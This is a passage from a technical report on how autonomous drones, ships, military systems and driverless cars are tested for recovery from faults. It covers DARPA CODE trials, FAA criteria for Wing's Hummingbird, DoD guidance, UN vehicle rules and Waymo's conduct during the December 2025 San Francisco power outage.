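The deadlock had not appeared in about 3,000 ground runs. If the flight had been like those runs, the chance of a deadlock would almost certainly have been below 0.1%, so different timing in flight is a more plausible explanation than bad luck. Most of the formal ground tests used simplified simulators, some running much faster than real time, and the team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the high-fidelity testbeds. Analysis might have caught the bug sooner. Two years earlier, engineers had used a model checker, a program that searches through the possible orders of events, on part of the software and found an error of exactly the same form.

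### Jamming without a jammer

Military testers have since used false data to imitate jamming. CODE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, developed drones that could keep working as a team without radio contact or satellite positioning. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes how testers created these conditions for RQ-23 TigerShark drones over China Lake, California, in April and May 2017.

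The White Force Network was software placed between the drone's autonomy software and everything else on board. A ground computer tracked simulated jammers, and when a drone came too close to one, the network deleted incoming messages before they reached the autonomy software. To simulate the loss of satellite positioning, the network added a growing error to the position sent to the autonomy software, while the autopilot kept the true position for safety.

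The autonomy used a false position while the autopilot used the correct one, so the network had to adjust the autonomy's commands. If the autonomy's position was 200 metres too far east and it planned to fly 800 metres east, it would send the autopilot to a point 1,000 metres from the drone's true position. The network subtracted the false 200 metres from the command, so the drone flew the planned 800 metres.

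A separate watchdog computer passed on only commands from an approved list. The pilots on the ground had their own radio link, so the trials could test how the autonomy coped with losing its teammates. If the pilots' link really failed for longer than a set time, a switch would disconnect the autonomy, interrupting the test so that the normal procedure for regaining contact could begin.

Scheidt and colleagues conclude that CODE demonstrated the abilities needed to operate in these conditions, but they don't give the number of runs or recoveries. Livermore and Leonard (2020), in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, a US Air Force handbook, report that the Navy later logged 45 flight hours with CODE over three days in June 2019, and 37 hours over nine flights that September. These figures show that the equipment could support a busy test programme, but they can't be used to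 calculate a recovery probability.

### Testing the watchdog

The White Force Network was based on TACE, a system that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed for testing autonomy safely. TACE mixes real and simulated vehicles and has an onboard watchdog that takes over if the autonomy breaks a safety limit. Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues designed scenarios to make the autonomy break these limits during TACE's early flights at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center (*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, 2015). The limits covered forbidden areas, the distance to other vehicles and the drone's bank angle.

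In *Taming the Terminator*, Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues (2018) report ten more scenarios at Edwards Air Force Base, including a lost link. In one, two real drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. After one found it, the other joined the pursuit and came too close, so the watchdog sent them to separate holding points. The watchdog ran on its own processor, so a crash of the autonomy software could not disable it. It could also suspend a test without ending the flight, which let the team change the scenario and try again.

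Simulated traffic lets testers run some tests that would be reckless with real aircraft. Livermore and Leonard point out that testers can put a real drone on a collision course with an aircraft that exists only in the drone's data. The software has to respond as it would to a real aircraft, but the sensors that should detect one need a separate test.

Livermore and Leonard also describe eight TACE flights in a test that began in February 2019 and met all three of its objectives. Testers repeated the scenarios that July on an aircraft with a top speed of 200 knots. The flights mainly tested the safety equipment. The Edwards team was still logging flight hours and watchdog failures to estimate how often the watchdog fails.

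A watchdog that works well also makes it harder to measure how often the autonomy recovers on its own. If the autonomy recovers in 12 of 20 runs and the watchdog takes over in the other 8, all 20 drones return. The autonomy's own recovery rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, because it might have recovered in any of those 8 runs without help. Testers should report the interventions separately.

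### A wooden stick and a missing propeller

Zhou and colleagues induced motor failures on a real 1.15-kilogram, four-rotor drone. They used software to stop a motor on two flights, and on a third an operator struck a propeller with a wooden stick. With one propeller removed, the drone flew a figure of eight on one flight and steered through a room on another while somebody moved the obstacles. It also flew through a forest with a failed rotor. The drone stayed under control on all six flights.

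A blow from a stick jammed a motor while the drone hovered 1 metre above the floor. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds, but the drone still sank to 0.45 metres before climbing back, spinning almost twice a second. It would have hit the floor if it had started at half a metre.

Zhou and colleagues ran 20 simulated flights for each condition. When the failure occurred while the drone was following a course, their software detected a stopped motor in 0.028 seconds and a lost propeller in 0.184 seconds. The drone recovered in every flight with a stopped motor but in 90% of those with a lost propeller, so a team that only stopped motors by software would have missed the harder case.

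By the formula used earlier for lost links, six recoveries in six flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, and even that figure treats six rather different flights as repeats of one test. The real flights also could not show that the new method was better than the older one. In simulation, the older method recovered from 70% of motor stops on a moving drone, so at that rate it would have had a 49% chance of surviving both real flights with a software stop.

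*Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) was more systematic. It flew a small four-rotor drone at several levels of damage, and included ten undamaged hovering flights as part of a baseline. Testing several levels can show where control begins to deteriorate, which a test with only a working motor and a failed one would miss.

### Jammed links and flights without satellites

Trials of lost links can report a high success rate yet provide little evidence about recovery. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports 20 field trials of a jammer, with a 95% success rate within 50 metres, where success meant disconnecting the drone. The one trial without a disconnection was effectively a control run, because the jammer was switched off. The paper itemises four trials with the jammer on. In three, the drone was on the ground. In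 the fourth, it was in the air and landed after losing its link. One recovery in one airborne trial is far too little data to estimate the probability of recovery.

For satellite positioning, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that most commercial drones respond to jamming with a fixed routine, such as hovering or returning home. An alternative is to navigate without satellites. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) tested a method that uses a height map to correct the drone's estimate of its own position. On five of the real flights it lists, the results were:

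| Flight | Typical error without the map | With the map | How the flight ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 m | 5 m | Test finished |
| 61 | 36 m | 13 m | Test finished |
| 205 | 31 m | 10 m | Test finished |
| 208 | 14 m | 11 m | Low battery |
| 242 | 9 m | 11 m | Low battery |

The map reduced the error on four flights and slightly increased it on the fifth. On flight 61, the method started with a position 32 metres from the true one and had corrected it by the end. These results are useful for long flights without satellite navigation, but a sudden loss of signal is a different test because the drone must also detect the loss and switch methods while moving.

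### Ships that hold position by computer

Some ships go through a more methodical version of these trials. A drilling or diving-support ship often has to stay in one place without anchors, so it uses dynamic positioning, in which a computer adjusts the thrusters using data from satellite receivers, compasses and wind sensors. If the ship drifts, it can damage a well or endanger a diver, so ships doing the riskier jobs generally have to hold position after any single failure of an active component, such as a generator or a thruster.

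Engineers first predict the effect of each failure with a failure modes and effects analysis. The crew then checks those predictions in proving trials. They take the ship to open water, set up the power system as it would be during work, and fail one component at a time. They might trip a generator, stop a thruster, unplug a network cable or disconnect a compass. After each failure, they compare the ship's movement and remaining power with the prediction, then restore the component before the next test. A thruster stuck at full power needs its own test because it pushes the ship out of position, whereas a stopped thruster only stops providing thrust.

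These trials can expose connections that the analysis missed. Suppose a ship has four thrusters, two on each of two switchboards, and the analysis predicts that losing switchboard A will stop only two of them. The crew cuts the power to A, and two thrusters stop as predicted. Ninety seconds later a third overheats and shuts down, because its cooling pump was also connected to A. The trial would have missed this fault if the crew had restored the power after a minute.

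A shortage of thrust may not show up in calm water. If each of the ship's four thrusters is running at 15% of its power when two are shut down for the trial, the remaining two can hold the ship in position at 30% each. In a gale that needs 60% from each of the four, the remaining two would each need 120%, and the ship would drift. The calm-water trial still shows that the remaining thrusters take over correctly, but engineers have to calculate whether they are strong enough for bad weather.

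### Few runs, mild faults and a crew that expects them

Some effects appear only when the real computer, vehicle and people work together. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 depended on timing that the ground runs had not reproduced. On Zhou and colleagues' drone, a failed rotor caused a fast spin that disturbed the motion sensors and distorted the lidar's scans, which made navigation harder. Live trials also show whether a crew can find the right switch, understand an alarm and agree on who is in control.

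The drawback of these trials is the small number of runs. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports 27 trials on real aircraft, 25 of them successful, and presents them as demonstrations without calculating a success rate. Those trials did not induce failures, so trials that do will often be fewer still. Recording more data per flight doesn't solve this. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) cautions that continuous telemetry is no substitute for independent repetition.

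A few live runs can still be a good check on a simulator if testers compare measurements as well as passes and failures. Zhou and colleagues' simulated drone took 32 milliseconds to detect a stopped motor while hovering, close to the 27 milliseconds measured in the stick test. This match supports at least the simulator's timing, whereas a single pass would have been weak evidence that the simulator was right.

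Teams also tend to choose faults they expect the vehicle to survive. The autopilot on the CODE drones still had the true position, and the camera fault on Deep Space 1 left the camera in the state the managers wanted. Zhou and colleagues did not attempt the loss of two rotors, and warn that strong wind could degrade control. A recovery rate measured with mild faults will overstate how often the vehicle recovers in service if worse faults occur there, so testers need to report the severity of the faults along with the result.

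The crew's expectation of a fault is harder to remove. A supervisor who knows that the link will drop at 10:15 may respond in two seconds, while one in the fourth hour of a quiet shift may take twenty. An aircraft flying at 30 metres a second covers 540 metres in those extra 18 seconds. Testers can reduce the bias by choosing the fault and its timing at random, including runs in which nothing fails, and keeping the schedule from the supervisor, though the safety pilot would still need to know it.

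## What certification rules and military guidance require

A regulator can limit a team's freedom to test only mild faults, or to stop after a few runs, by naming failures that a vehicle must survive before it enters service. The FAA did this in January 2024 for the Hummingbird, a delivery drone from Google's sister company Wing, in a Federal Register notice titled *Airworthiness Criteria*. The Hummingbird weighs about 15 pounds and cruises at up to 68 knots (35 metres a second), no higher than 400 feet. Wing plans to fly it over people and out of its pilot's sight, with up to 20 drones per pilot.

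The criteria apply only to this model and contain few numbers. Wing must get the FAA to accept a "means of compliance" that sets out the details of each test, which depend on the level of reliability Wing proposes. Outsiders can therefore see what kinds of test the Hummingbird must pass, but not how many hours it must fly.

### Reliable flight and safe failure

Section 300 of the criteria requires a series of flights without loss of control, loss of flight, loss of containment, or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. Loss of flight means the drone cannot complete its flight as planned. It includes a parachute descent that ends outside the recovery area, even if nobody is hurt. The criteria don't define containment, but the word normally means staying inside the approved area.

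Several rules make it harder to get a flattering result. Once a drone has started these tests, the report must include all its flights. The flights must cover a realistic mix of routes and the worst combinations of 13 factors, such as distance, weight, wind and temperature. Wing may not give the drone extra maintenance or use ground equipment that exceeds the minimum specification for service.

Section 305 requires Wing to show by test that a "probable failure" does not lead to a loss of control or containment. The tests must cover at least the propulsion, the radio link, satellite positioning, flight controls with a single point of failure, and the control station. Each test must take place at the critical phase of flight.

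Loss of flight is missing from the outcomes that section 305 forbids, so the two sections can give opposite verdicts on the same event:

| After a motor fails, the drone | Section 300 | Section 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Lands under control in an empty field that is not in the test plan | Fail | Pass |
| Flies out of its approved area | Fail | Fail |
| Tumbles to the ground | Fail | Fail |

The FAA says that section 300 measures the reliability of the system "and not the consequence of failure", which section 305 covers. Two imaginary drones show why the FAA needs both sections. The first has a motor failure once every 100 hours but lands under control in the nearest field each time. The second has a motor failure once every 10,000 hours and crashes each time. Over 100,000 hours, the first makes about 1,000 unplanned landings and the second crashes about ten times.

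A 1,000-hour test series under section 300 would almost certainly reveal the first drone's unreliable motors, since it would make about ten forced landings. The second drone would have a 90% chance of finishing the series without a motor failure. Under section 305, the first drone would pass, but the second would crash the first time somebody stopped a motor. If the FAA had combined the results into one score, a manufacturer could have used a good emergency landing to make up for an unreliable motor, or a reliable motor to make up for a bad emergency landing.

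In terms of the earlier loss equation, section 300 is mainly about how often things go wrong, and section 305 is about recovery. But section 305 doesn't set a recovery probability or the number of times Wing must repeat each failure.

### Twenty drones and one pilot

Section 305 requires every failure test to use the highest ratio of aircraft to pilots, which for the Hummingbird is 20 to 1. A pilot with 20 drones may be dealing with another one when a drone's satellite receiver fails. If each drone needs three minutes of attention every two hours, 20 drones take up half of the pilot's time, compared with 2.5% for one drone. A recovery that depends on a quick decision by the pilot could therefore succeed nearly every time in a one-to-one test but fail about half the time in service.

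Some failures also affect the whole fleet. When a control station fails, all 20 drones lose their pilot at once. If they all return to the same pad at the same height, as in the earlier example of the restarted radio mast, a test with one drone will not reveal the risk of collision.

ALPA, the pilots' union, asked the FAA to establish whether one person can safely fly several drones before the agency wrote any criteria. The FAA replied that Wing would have to demonstrate reliability and the handling of probable failures at the highest ratio of drones to pilots, "without exceptional piloting skill or alertness". It also treats 20 drones to one pilot as the limit for this type of certification.

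This is a reasonable answer if the other 19 drones keep the pilot realistically busy. If they cruise in calm air while one loses a motor, the pilot will be almost as free to respond as in a one-to-one test. The criteria don't specify how much work the other drones must create, so the test's realism depends largely on the test plan.

### Lost links and bad weather

Under section 120, a drone that loses its link must "automatically and immediately" carry out a safe action chosen in advance. The action can be to fly a set route, circle, land or end the flight. The flight manual must describe the action and state the minimum link quality needed to assure the pilot of control. The drone may not take off with a link below that minimum.

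The definition matters when a drone flies behind a tower block and keeps losing its link for a second at a time. A strict limit will make it abandon many deliveries it could have completed, but a loose one may let it keep flying for a long time when the pilot can't reliably control it.

Section 310 lists abilities that Wing must demonstrate by test. The drone has to let the pilot regain command after a lost link, stop a flight safely, and abort a take-off. It must also abort a landing and go around, unless Wing shows that its landings don't create a hazard. Wing must test other abilities, such as staying inside an electronic boundary, avoiding other aircraft, and continuing to fly with degraded propulsion, only if it asks for approval to use them. A drone that loses a motor can therefore meet the criteria by landing under control, without Wing having to show that it could fly home.

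Section 130 covers rain, snow and icing. If Wing wants approval for rain, the drone's design must let it fly in the approved amount of rain without losing control. For weather that isn't approved, Wing must write limits that prohibit knowingly flying into it. Wing must also either write limits that prevent accidental entry, or give the drone a way to detect such weather and show that the drone can avoid or leave it.

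A manufacturer that chooses the written limits doesn't have to test whether the drone can escape bad weather. The limits might, for example, require the operator to check a forecast before each flight. If the forecast is wrong and ice forms on the propellers, the drone may respond in a way nobody has tested. Wing has not asked for approval to fly in known icing.

### What the pilots asked for

ALPA wanted rules for drones that enter bad weather by accident. The FAA called this an anomalous situation outside the scope of section 130, and said tests in unapproved weather were "beyond the level of rigor needed for these aircraft". It added that section 130 already contains requirements to detect bad weather. However, the criteria list detection as only one of two options.

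The FAA's point about proportion is reasonable, because repeatedly flying a 15-pound drone into ice would destroy many drones, and each crash in service would probably do less damage than the crash of a larger aircraft. But testers could check the drone's escape without real ice by sending it a false icing warning in clear air and seeing whether it leaves the area or lands. This would test most of the response cheaply, though not whether the drone's sensor detects ice or how the drone flies with ice on its propellers.

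ALPA also asked for a maximum failure rate for critical parts, and suggested that the systems that keep the drone clear of other traffic should fail no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA replied that it had considered the drone's size, speed, height and operating limits, and could address the risk without prescribing a rate. Wing must define maintenance instructions or life limits for essential parts, and any life limits depend on the failure-free hours flown by the test aircraft with the most flight time.

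No flight test could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure. ALPA's more general request is harder to dismiss. The FAA could publish a modest figure, such as the rate of serious failures that the Hummingbird's test hours can rule out at 95% confidence, so that the public could compare the drone with others. Currently, two drone models could pass criteria with the same wording after very different amounts of testing.

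For emergencies, ALPA recommended a written account of every action the drone would take, in order, after a problem with its guidance, until it had no options left. It also recommended testing those actions. The FAA considered the required flight manual entry sufficient for the account, and left the tests to section 310 and the means of compliance.

This leaves some doubt about the later steps. The entry for a lost link might read "return to the depot", but an engineer would also want to know what the drone does if the route is closed, if its battery can't cover the distance, and if its satellite receiver then fails. Testing only the return would not check these fallbacks.

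### What the manufacturers asked for

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected that one failure could force a manufacturer to restart its flight hours from zero. It proposed that a manufacturer that finds the cause and proves a fix should have to fly only extra hours in proportion to the risk. The FAA did not commit to a formula. It may ask for no extra hours, some, or a complete restart, depending on how much redesign the failure requires.

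Statistics support part of the coalition's case. As with the lost-link trials, keeping all the recorded hours takes less further testing than a restart if the failure comes late in the series, but more if it comes early. If a 1,000-hour series fails after 900 hours, for example, about 680 more hours without another failure would support the same limit on the failure rate as a new failure-free 1,000-hour series. The earlier hours can't be counted this way after a major redesign, because they tested a different design.

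The coalition also argued that a precautionary landing should not count as a failure if the drone demonstrably chose a safer place to land. For example, a health monitor might detect a worn bearing and land the drone somewhere safe before the motor fails. The FAA agreed that these systems may improve safety, but it will still count any landing outside the sites agreed in the test plan as a failure under section 300.

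The FAA's position prevents a drone that lands in a field once a day from appearing perfectly reliable. Frequent landings are also dangerous, as the earlier calculation about false alarms showed. But the rule gives manufacturers a reason to make their health monitors less sensitive. If a drone with a worn bearing has a 95% chance of getting home, a monitor that ignores the bearing will usually produce a better test record than one that orders a landing.

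Section 305 only partly corrects this incentive. Its tests cover how the drone performs after a motor has failed, but not the monitor's decision to land before a failure. Testers could assess that decision by fitting worn parts and scoring it separately. The manufacturer can also agree with the FAA on more emergency sites in advance, although a drone in service may not have one nearby.

Wing and three industry groups also objected to the FAA's explanation, in its 2023 proposal, that the drone must detect "any" hazard on the ground and "always" land "well clear" of people and obstacles. They said that neither a person nor a machine could meet that standard, and that no test could prove that a drone met it. The FAA answered that these words were explanations and examples, not part of the criteria, and that a test would be acceptable if it did not result in an unsafe condition.

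The Federal Register notice still requires that no foreseeable loss or degradation of an external service or signal leave the drone uncontrolled, uncontained or unsafe. A power cut at the depot is clearly foreseeable, but people could disagree about a mobile network that fails across a whole city just as the satellite signal becomes unreliable.

### What Part 108 would change

Wing applied for certification in September 2018, but its criteria did not take effect until February 2024. Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would create general rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. A manufacturer would declare that its drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, and the drone would not need its own type certificate.

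The required failure tests would then depend largely on those standards. Results could be easier to compare under shared standards than under individual criteria with private test plans. But the FAA would rely more on the manufacturer's own declaration, so the standards would need to specify details that the Hummingbird criteria leave open, such as the number of repeats and the conditions for each failure.

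The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. There would be exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the original comments dealt with right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on that subject and on the devices that make aircraft electronically visible.

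The change would make the drone's receiver for those broadcasts a critical part. If the receiver fails without warning, every aircraft will appear not to be broadcasting, and the drone may hold its course when it should give way. Flying a broadcasting aircraft near a drone with no faults wouldn't reveal this problem. Testers would have to disable the receiver during the encounter and check that the drone detects the fault instead of treating the lack of broadcasts as a sign that no aircraft are nearby.

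The final rule had not appeared by early December 2026. It was due by 7 December, 16 months after the proposal, and AVweb reported that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July. An earlier presidential deadline, around 1 February, had passed. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes part of the delay to a government shutdown and the reopened comments. It also quotes Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, as expecting the final text to be very close to the proposal. Until the final rule is published, Part 108 indicates what the FAA intends, but manufacturers can't use it to certify anything.

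### Military rules and advice

The US military has no single equivalent of section 305. It has two binding documents and a longer one that only gives advice:

| Document | Binding? | Systems covered | What it contains on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Minimise the probability and consequences of failures |
| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Yes, with a route for exceptions | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but not reinforcement learning or generative AI | Explore failure states and conditions outside the expected bounds |
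| Developmental test guidebook (2025) | No | Military autonomous systems that act physically | Test failure paths and every stage of the decision loop |

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), like the FAA, distinguishes between the probability of failures and their consequences, and it calls for systems that limit both. It requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, such as military delivery drones.

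The directive also requires a weapon to end an engagement, or get further input from its operator before continuing, if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that the operator intended. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so a good test would cut the link just as the weapon detects that it can't stay within its limits, and check that it ends the engagement. The directive doesn't prescribe this test or set an acceptable failure rate, although it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

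The military guidance goes further than the Hummingbird criteria on software changes made after a system enters service. Testers must confirm that an update has not degraded critical safety features, and look for new operating states. If the Pentagon's director of operational testing orders it, each new state gets its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states can lead to new tests of the whole system. Testing these transitions is sensible, since Chambers and colleagues found that a drone ignored its operator while switching between two modes.

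The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, which check whether a system works in realistic military use, and tests of the system's survivability and lethality. Test organisations must combine live systems with simulation to explore failure states and degraded performance safely. Their plans must also account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, such as corrupted data. The organisations must document unexpected outcomes and keep an independent set of test data that the developer never sees.

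The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions when it leaves its expected performance range, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. An aircraft that handles a frozen sensor correctly could still fail this evaluation if its operator mistakes the automatic turn for a malfunction and switches the autonomy off.

But the manual, unlike section 305, doesn't list particular failures. A test team could simulate a failed engine, leave out a frozen position reading, and still claim to have explored failure states. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Both were to be added when the test procedures had matured. The manual therefore offers no procedure for testing a vision-language model that chooses a drone's emergency landing site, as in the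 simulations by Ortiz and colleagues.

### The guidebook's failure paths

The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 is much more specific about methods, but it is, in its own words, "not a directive". It defines a failure path as a sequence of events or operations that could lead to an error or another unwanted result. Testers identify such paths and then deliberately create the conditions for them. The guidebook's examples include invalid inputs, slow or broken networks, exhausted memory, failed database connections, and simultaneous operations that interfere with each other. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 was a timing problem of this last type.

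For each path, testers check that the system reports and logs the error, then recovers by a retry or a fallback, or at least loses its functions gradually. On the delivery drone, they might fill the flight computer's memory while the drone is comparing its satellite receivers. The drone should drop a less important job, such as storing video, and keep checking its position. If it drops the comparison instead, it fails the test even if the flight ends well.

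This method is mainly for software. The examples don't include a seized motor or a cracked propeller, and the only further reading is a general software engineering textbook. The guidebook also warns that complex systems have too many paths to map completely, and that some failures don't appear immediately under test conditions.

Its discussion of the decision loop is more useful for physical faults. The loop has four stages, called observe, orient, decide and act, and the guidebook lists difficulties for testers at each one. Applied to a frozen satellite receiver, they lead to tests like these:

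| Stage | Difficulty listed in the guidebook | Possible test on the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Sensor failure modes and the system's own monitoring | Freeze one receiver and time the alarm |
| Orient | How observations support perception | Check which receiver the drone trusts, and where it places itself on the map |
| Decide | Unusual conditions and conflicting behaviours | Add a low battery, so that one rule orders a return and another a hover |
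| Act | Redundancy and stable control | Check that the drone brakes before the fence in a strong wind |

The guidebook warns that a delay, miscalibration or failure in one stage can cause problems in the others. Testing the stages separately therefore isn't enough. For example, the alarm might take 2 seconds and the decision 3, each within its own limit, but the combined delay could still make the drone start braking too late.

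For systems with human oversight, testers should also examine how quickly sensor data reaches the display and how well the operator can interpret it. If video from a drone flying at 30 metres a second arrives 2 seconds late, the drone is already 60 metres past the position the operator sees, even if every onboard part is working.

### Are the military documents still in force?

The directive is the least settled of the three. President Trump ordered the department to update it by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No revised text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version probably still applies. Its scope may change, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions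 instead of replacing them. A narrower definition could exempt some systems from the directive's test requirements even if those requirements stay the same.

The manual also appears to be in force, though the evidence for this is weaker. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition school, has entries up to April 2026 and lists the December 2024 instruction that the manual is based on.

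The organisations that apply these documents are changing too. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a memorandum of 30 September 2026 put a small Pentagon office in charge of developing a purchasing process based on rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill, not yet law when the article appeared, would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests. Specialist testers might understand these systems better, but a command that wants equipment quickly could also be tempted to accept weak evidence about rare failures.

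Even settled guidance has limited effect if it is not binding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review of ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo, not a binding instruction. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them, but four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

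Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because Manual 5000.101 requires a plan for detecting changes in a system or its surroundings that call for new tests. If the manual covers those three projects, they must have such a plan. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, so project teams are less likely to get help.

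### Cars that must be able to stop

Road-vehicle rules put more emphasis on the safe state, called a minimal risk condition. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The system must monitor itself for failures. When it can no longer continue, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start braking to a standstill, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt. After a severe failure, it can start braking immediately.

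The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the amended regulation permits, it travels about 360 metres during the ten-second wait for the driver and another 160 while braking. If the system requests a driver takeover because fog is reducing its sensors' range, the car therefore needs a little over half a kilometre of usable road. If a fault has already left the system unable to detect the road ahead, it can't safely wait for the driver.

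The regulation requires the manufacturer to supply an analysis of hazards and failures, using a method such as a fault tree or STPA. The approval authority must then simulate an internal fault in at least one unit of the system and check the response. It does not test simultaneous failures. If the system has 20 units, the authority could simulate a fault in one and rely on the manufacturer's evidence for the other 19.

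The FAA takes almost the opposite approach to Wing's Hummingbird drone. It names several failures that Wing must test, but it does not expect "analytical evaluation" to be part of the process for sections 300 and 305. Tests will probably give more direct evidence than analysis about the listed failures. Analysis is better at finding problems such as a shared cooling pump or a route home that sends 20 drones to one pad, provided that someone then tests for them.

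A 2022 EU regulation requires fully automated vehicles, which have no driver to take over, to detect failures, respond to them and bring themselves to a minimal risk condition. A vehicle may then set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Otherwise, a car with a loose cable could restart its computer, find no error message and drive away with the cable still loose.

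UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving. It combines tests with a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports from vehicles in service. This combination suits systems with more possible failures than any authority could test, but it gives more weight to documents that the manufacturer writes about itself.

### What a pass leaves untested

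If the Hummingbird passes the section 305 tests, the FAA will know that it stayed under control and inside its area when certain parts failed at the critical phase of flight. This is much stronger evidence than a long record of flights in which nothing broke. But the FAA can't estimate the probability of recovery unless the test plan includes enough repeats, because a drone that recovers from only half its motor failures has a 50% chance of passing a single test.

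The list of failures names parts but not how they can fail. Testers could satisfy the entry for satellite positioning by switching the receiver off, which any drone should detect, but the same drone might fly through a fence if its reported position froze. Testers could likewise stop a motor in software, although the simulated flights by Zhou and colleagues showed that losing a propeller can be harder to survive.

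The list also does not name height sensors, even though faulty lidar readings led to the two crashes of Amazon's MK30 in Oregon. A single lidar might fall under the entry for flight control components with a single point of failure, and the FAA can ask for more than the minimum. But a manufacturer could argue that the entry does not apply because the drone has other ways to estimate its height. An explicit requirement to test false height readings would remove this ambiguity.

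The largest gap may be in testing combinations of faults and conditions. Section 300 requires tests in the worst combinations of wind, weight and weather, but it doesn't require any part to fail during them. Section 305 requires tests with failed parts, but it doesn't mention wind or rain. A drone could handle a motor failure in calm air and complete a delivery in a strong crosswind, but still hit a wall when a motor fails in that crosswind. Neither section clearly requires a test of two independent faults at once, such as a lost link and a faulty lidar.

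Engineers' choice of the critical phase also depends on what they already know. A lost link could be most dangerous in the half second when a drone releases its parcel, although engineers may expect the worst time to be cruise at full speed. If a team doesn't search in simulation first, it can run the test correctly in the wrong phase and still pass.

The car rules have a similar limit. An authority that tests a car by making one unit fail at a time will not reproduce an event such as the San Francisco power cut, in which the traffic signals failed but the cars had no internal fault.

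## What deployed systems have shown

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic signals. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, the largest US operator, spent time in the affected area. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but by evening many were stopped in traffic.

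### A car that waits for an answer

A Waymo car that is unsure about a dark traffic signal can ask a remote human helper to confirm that it may go. The car waits in place for an answer, which normally doesn't take long. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power outage, but that a surge in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

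The best evidence comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) gives the company's figures, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures from the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
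| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation behind the outage and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
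| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars |

Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge began. The suspension stopped new trips but did not free the cars already stuck.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts retrievals at 63 or more. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside crews or tow trucks and two cases in which first responders moved a car. The city has records of at least four such cases involving first responders.

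The 829 cars in the area made more than 1,500 long stops, an average of nearly two per car, though SFCTA and KQED both describe this figure as the number of stalled robotaxis. Waymo points out that some of the stops happened in congestion or behind other stationary vehicles and had nothing to do with dark signals. The count is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of long waits for a helper.

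The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and one public transit vehicle was held up for 41 minutes.

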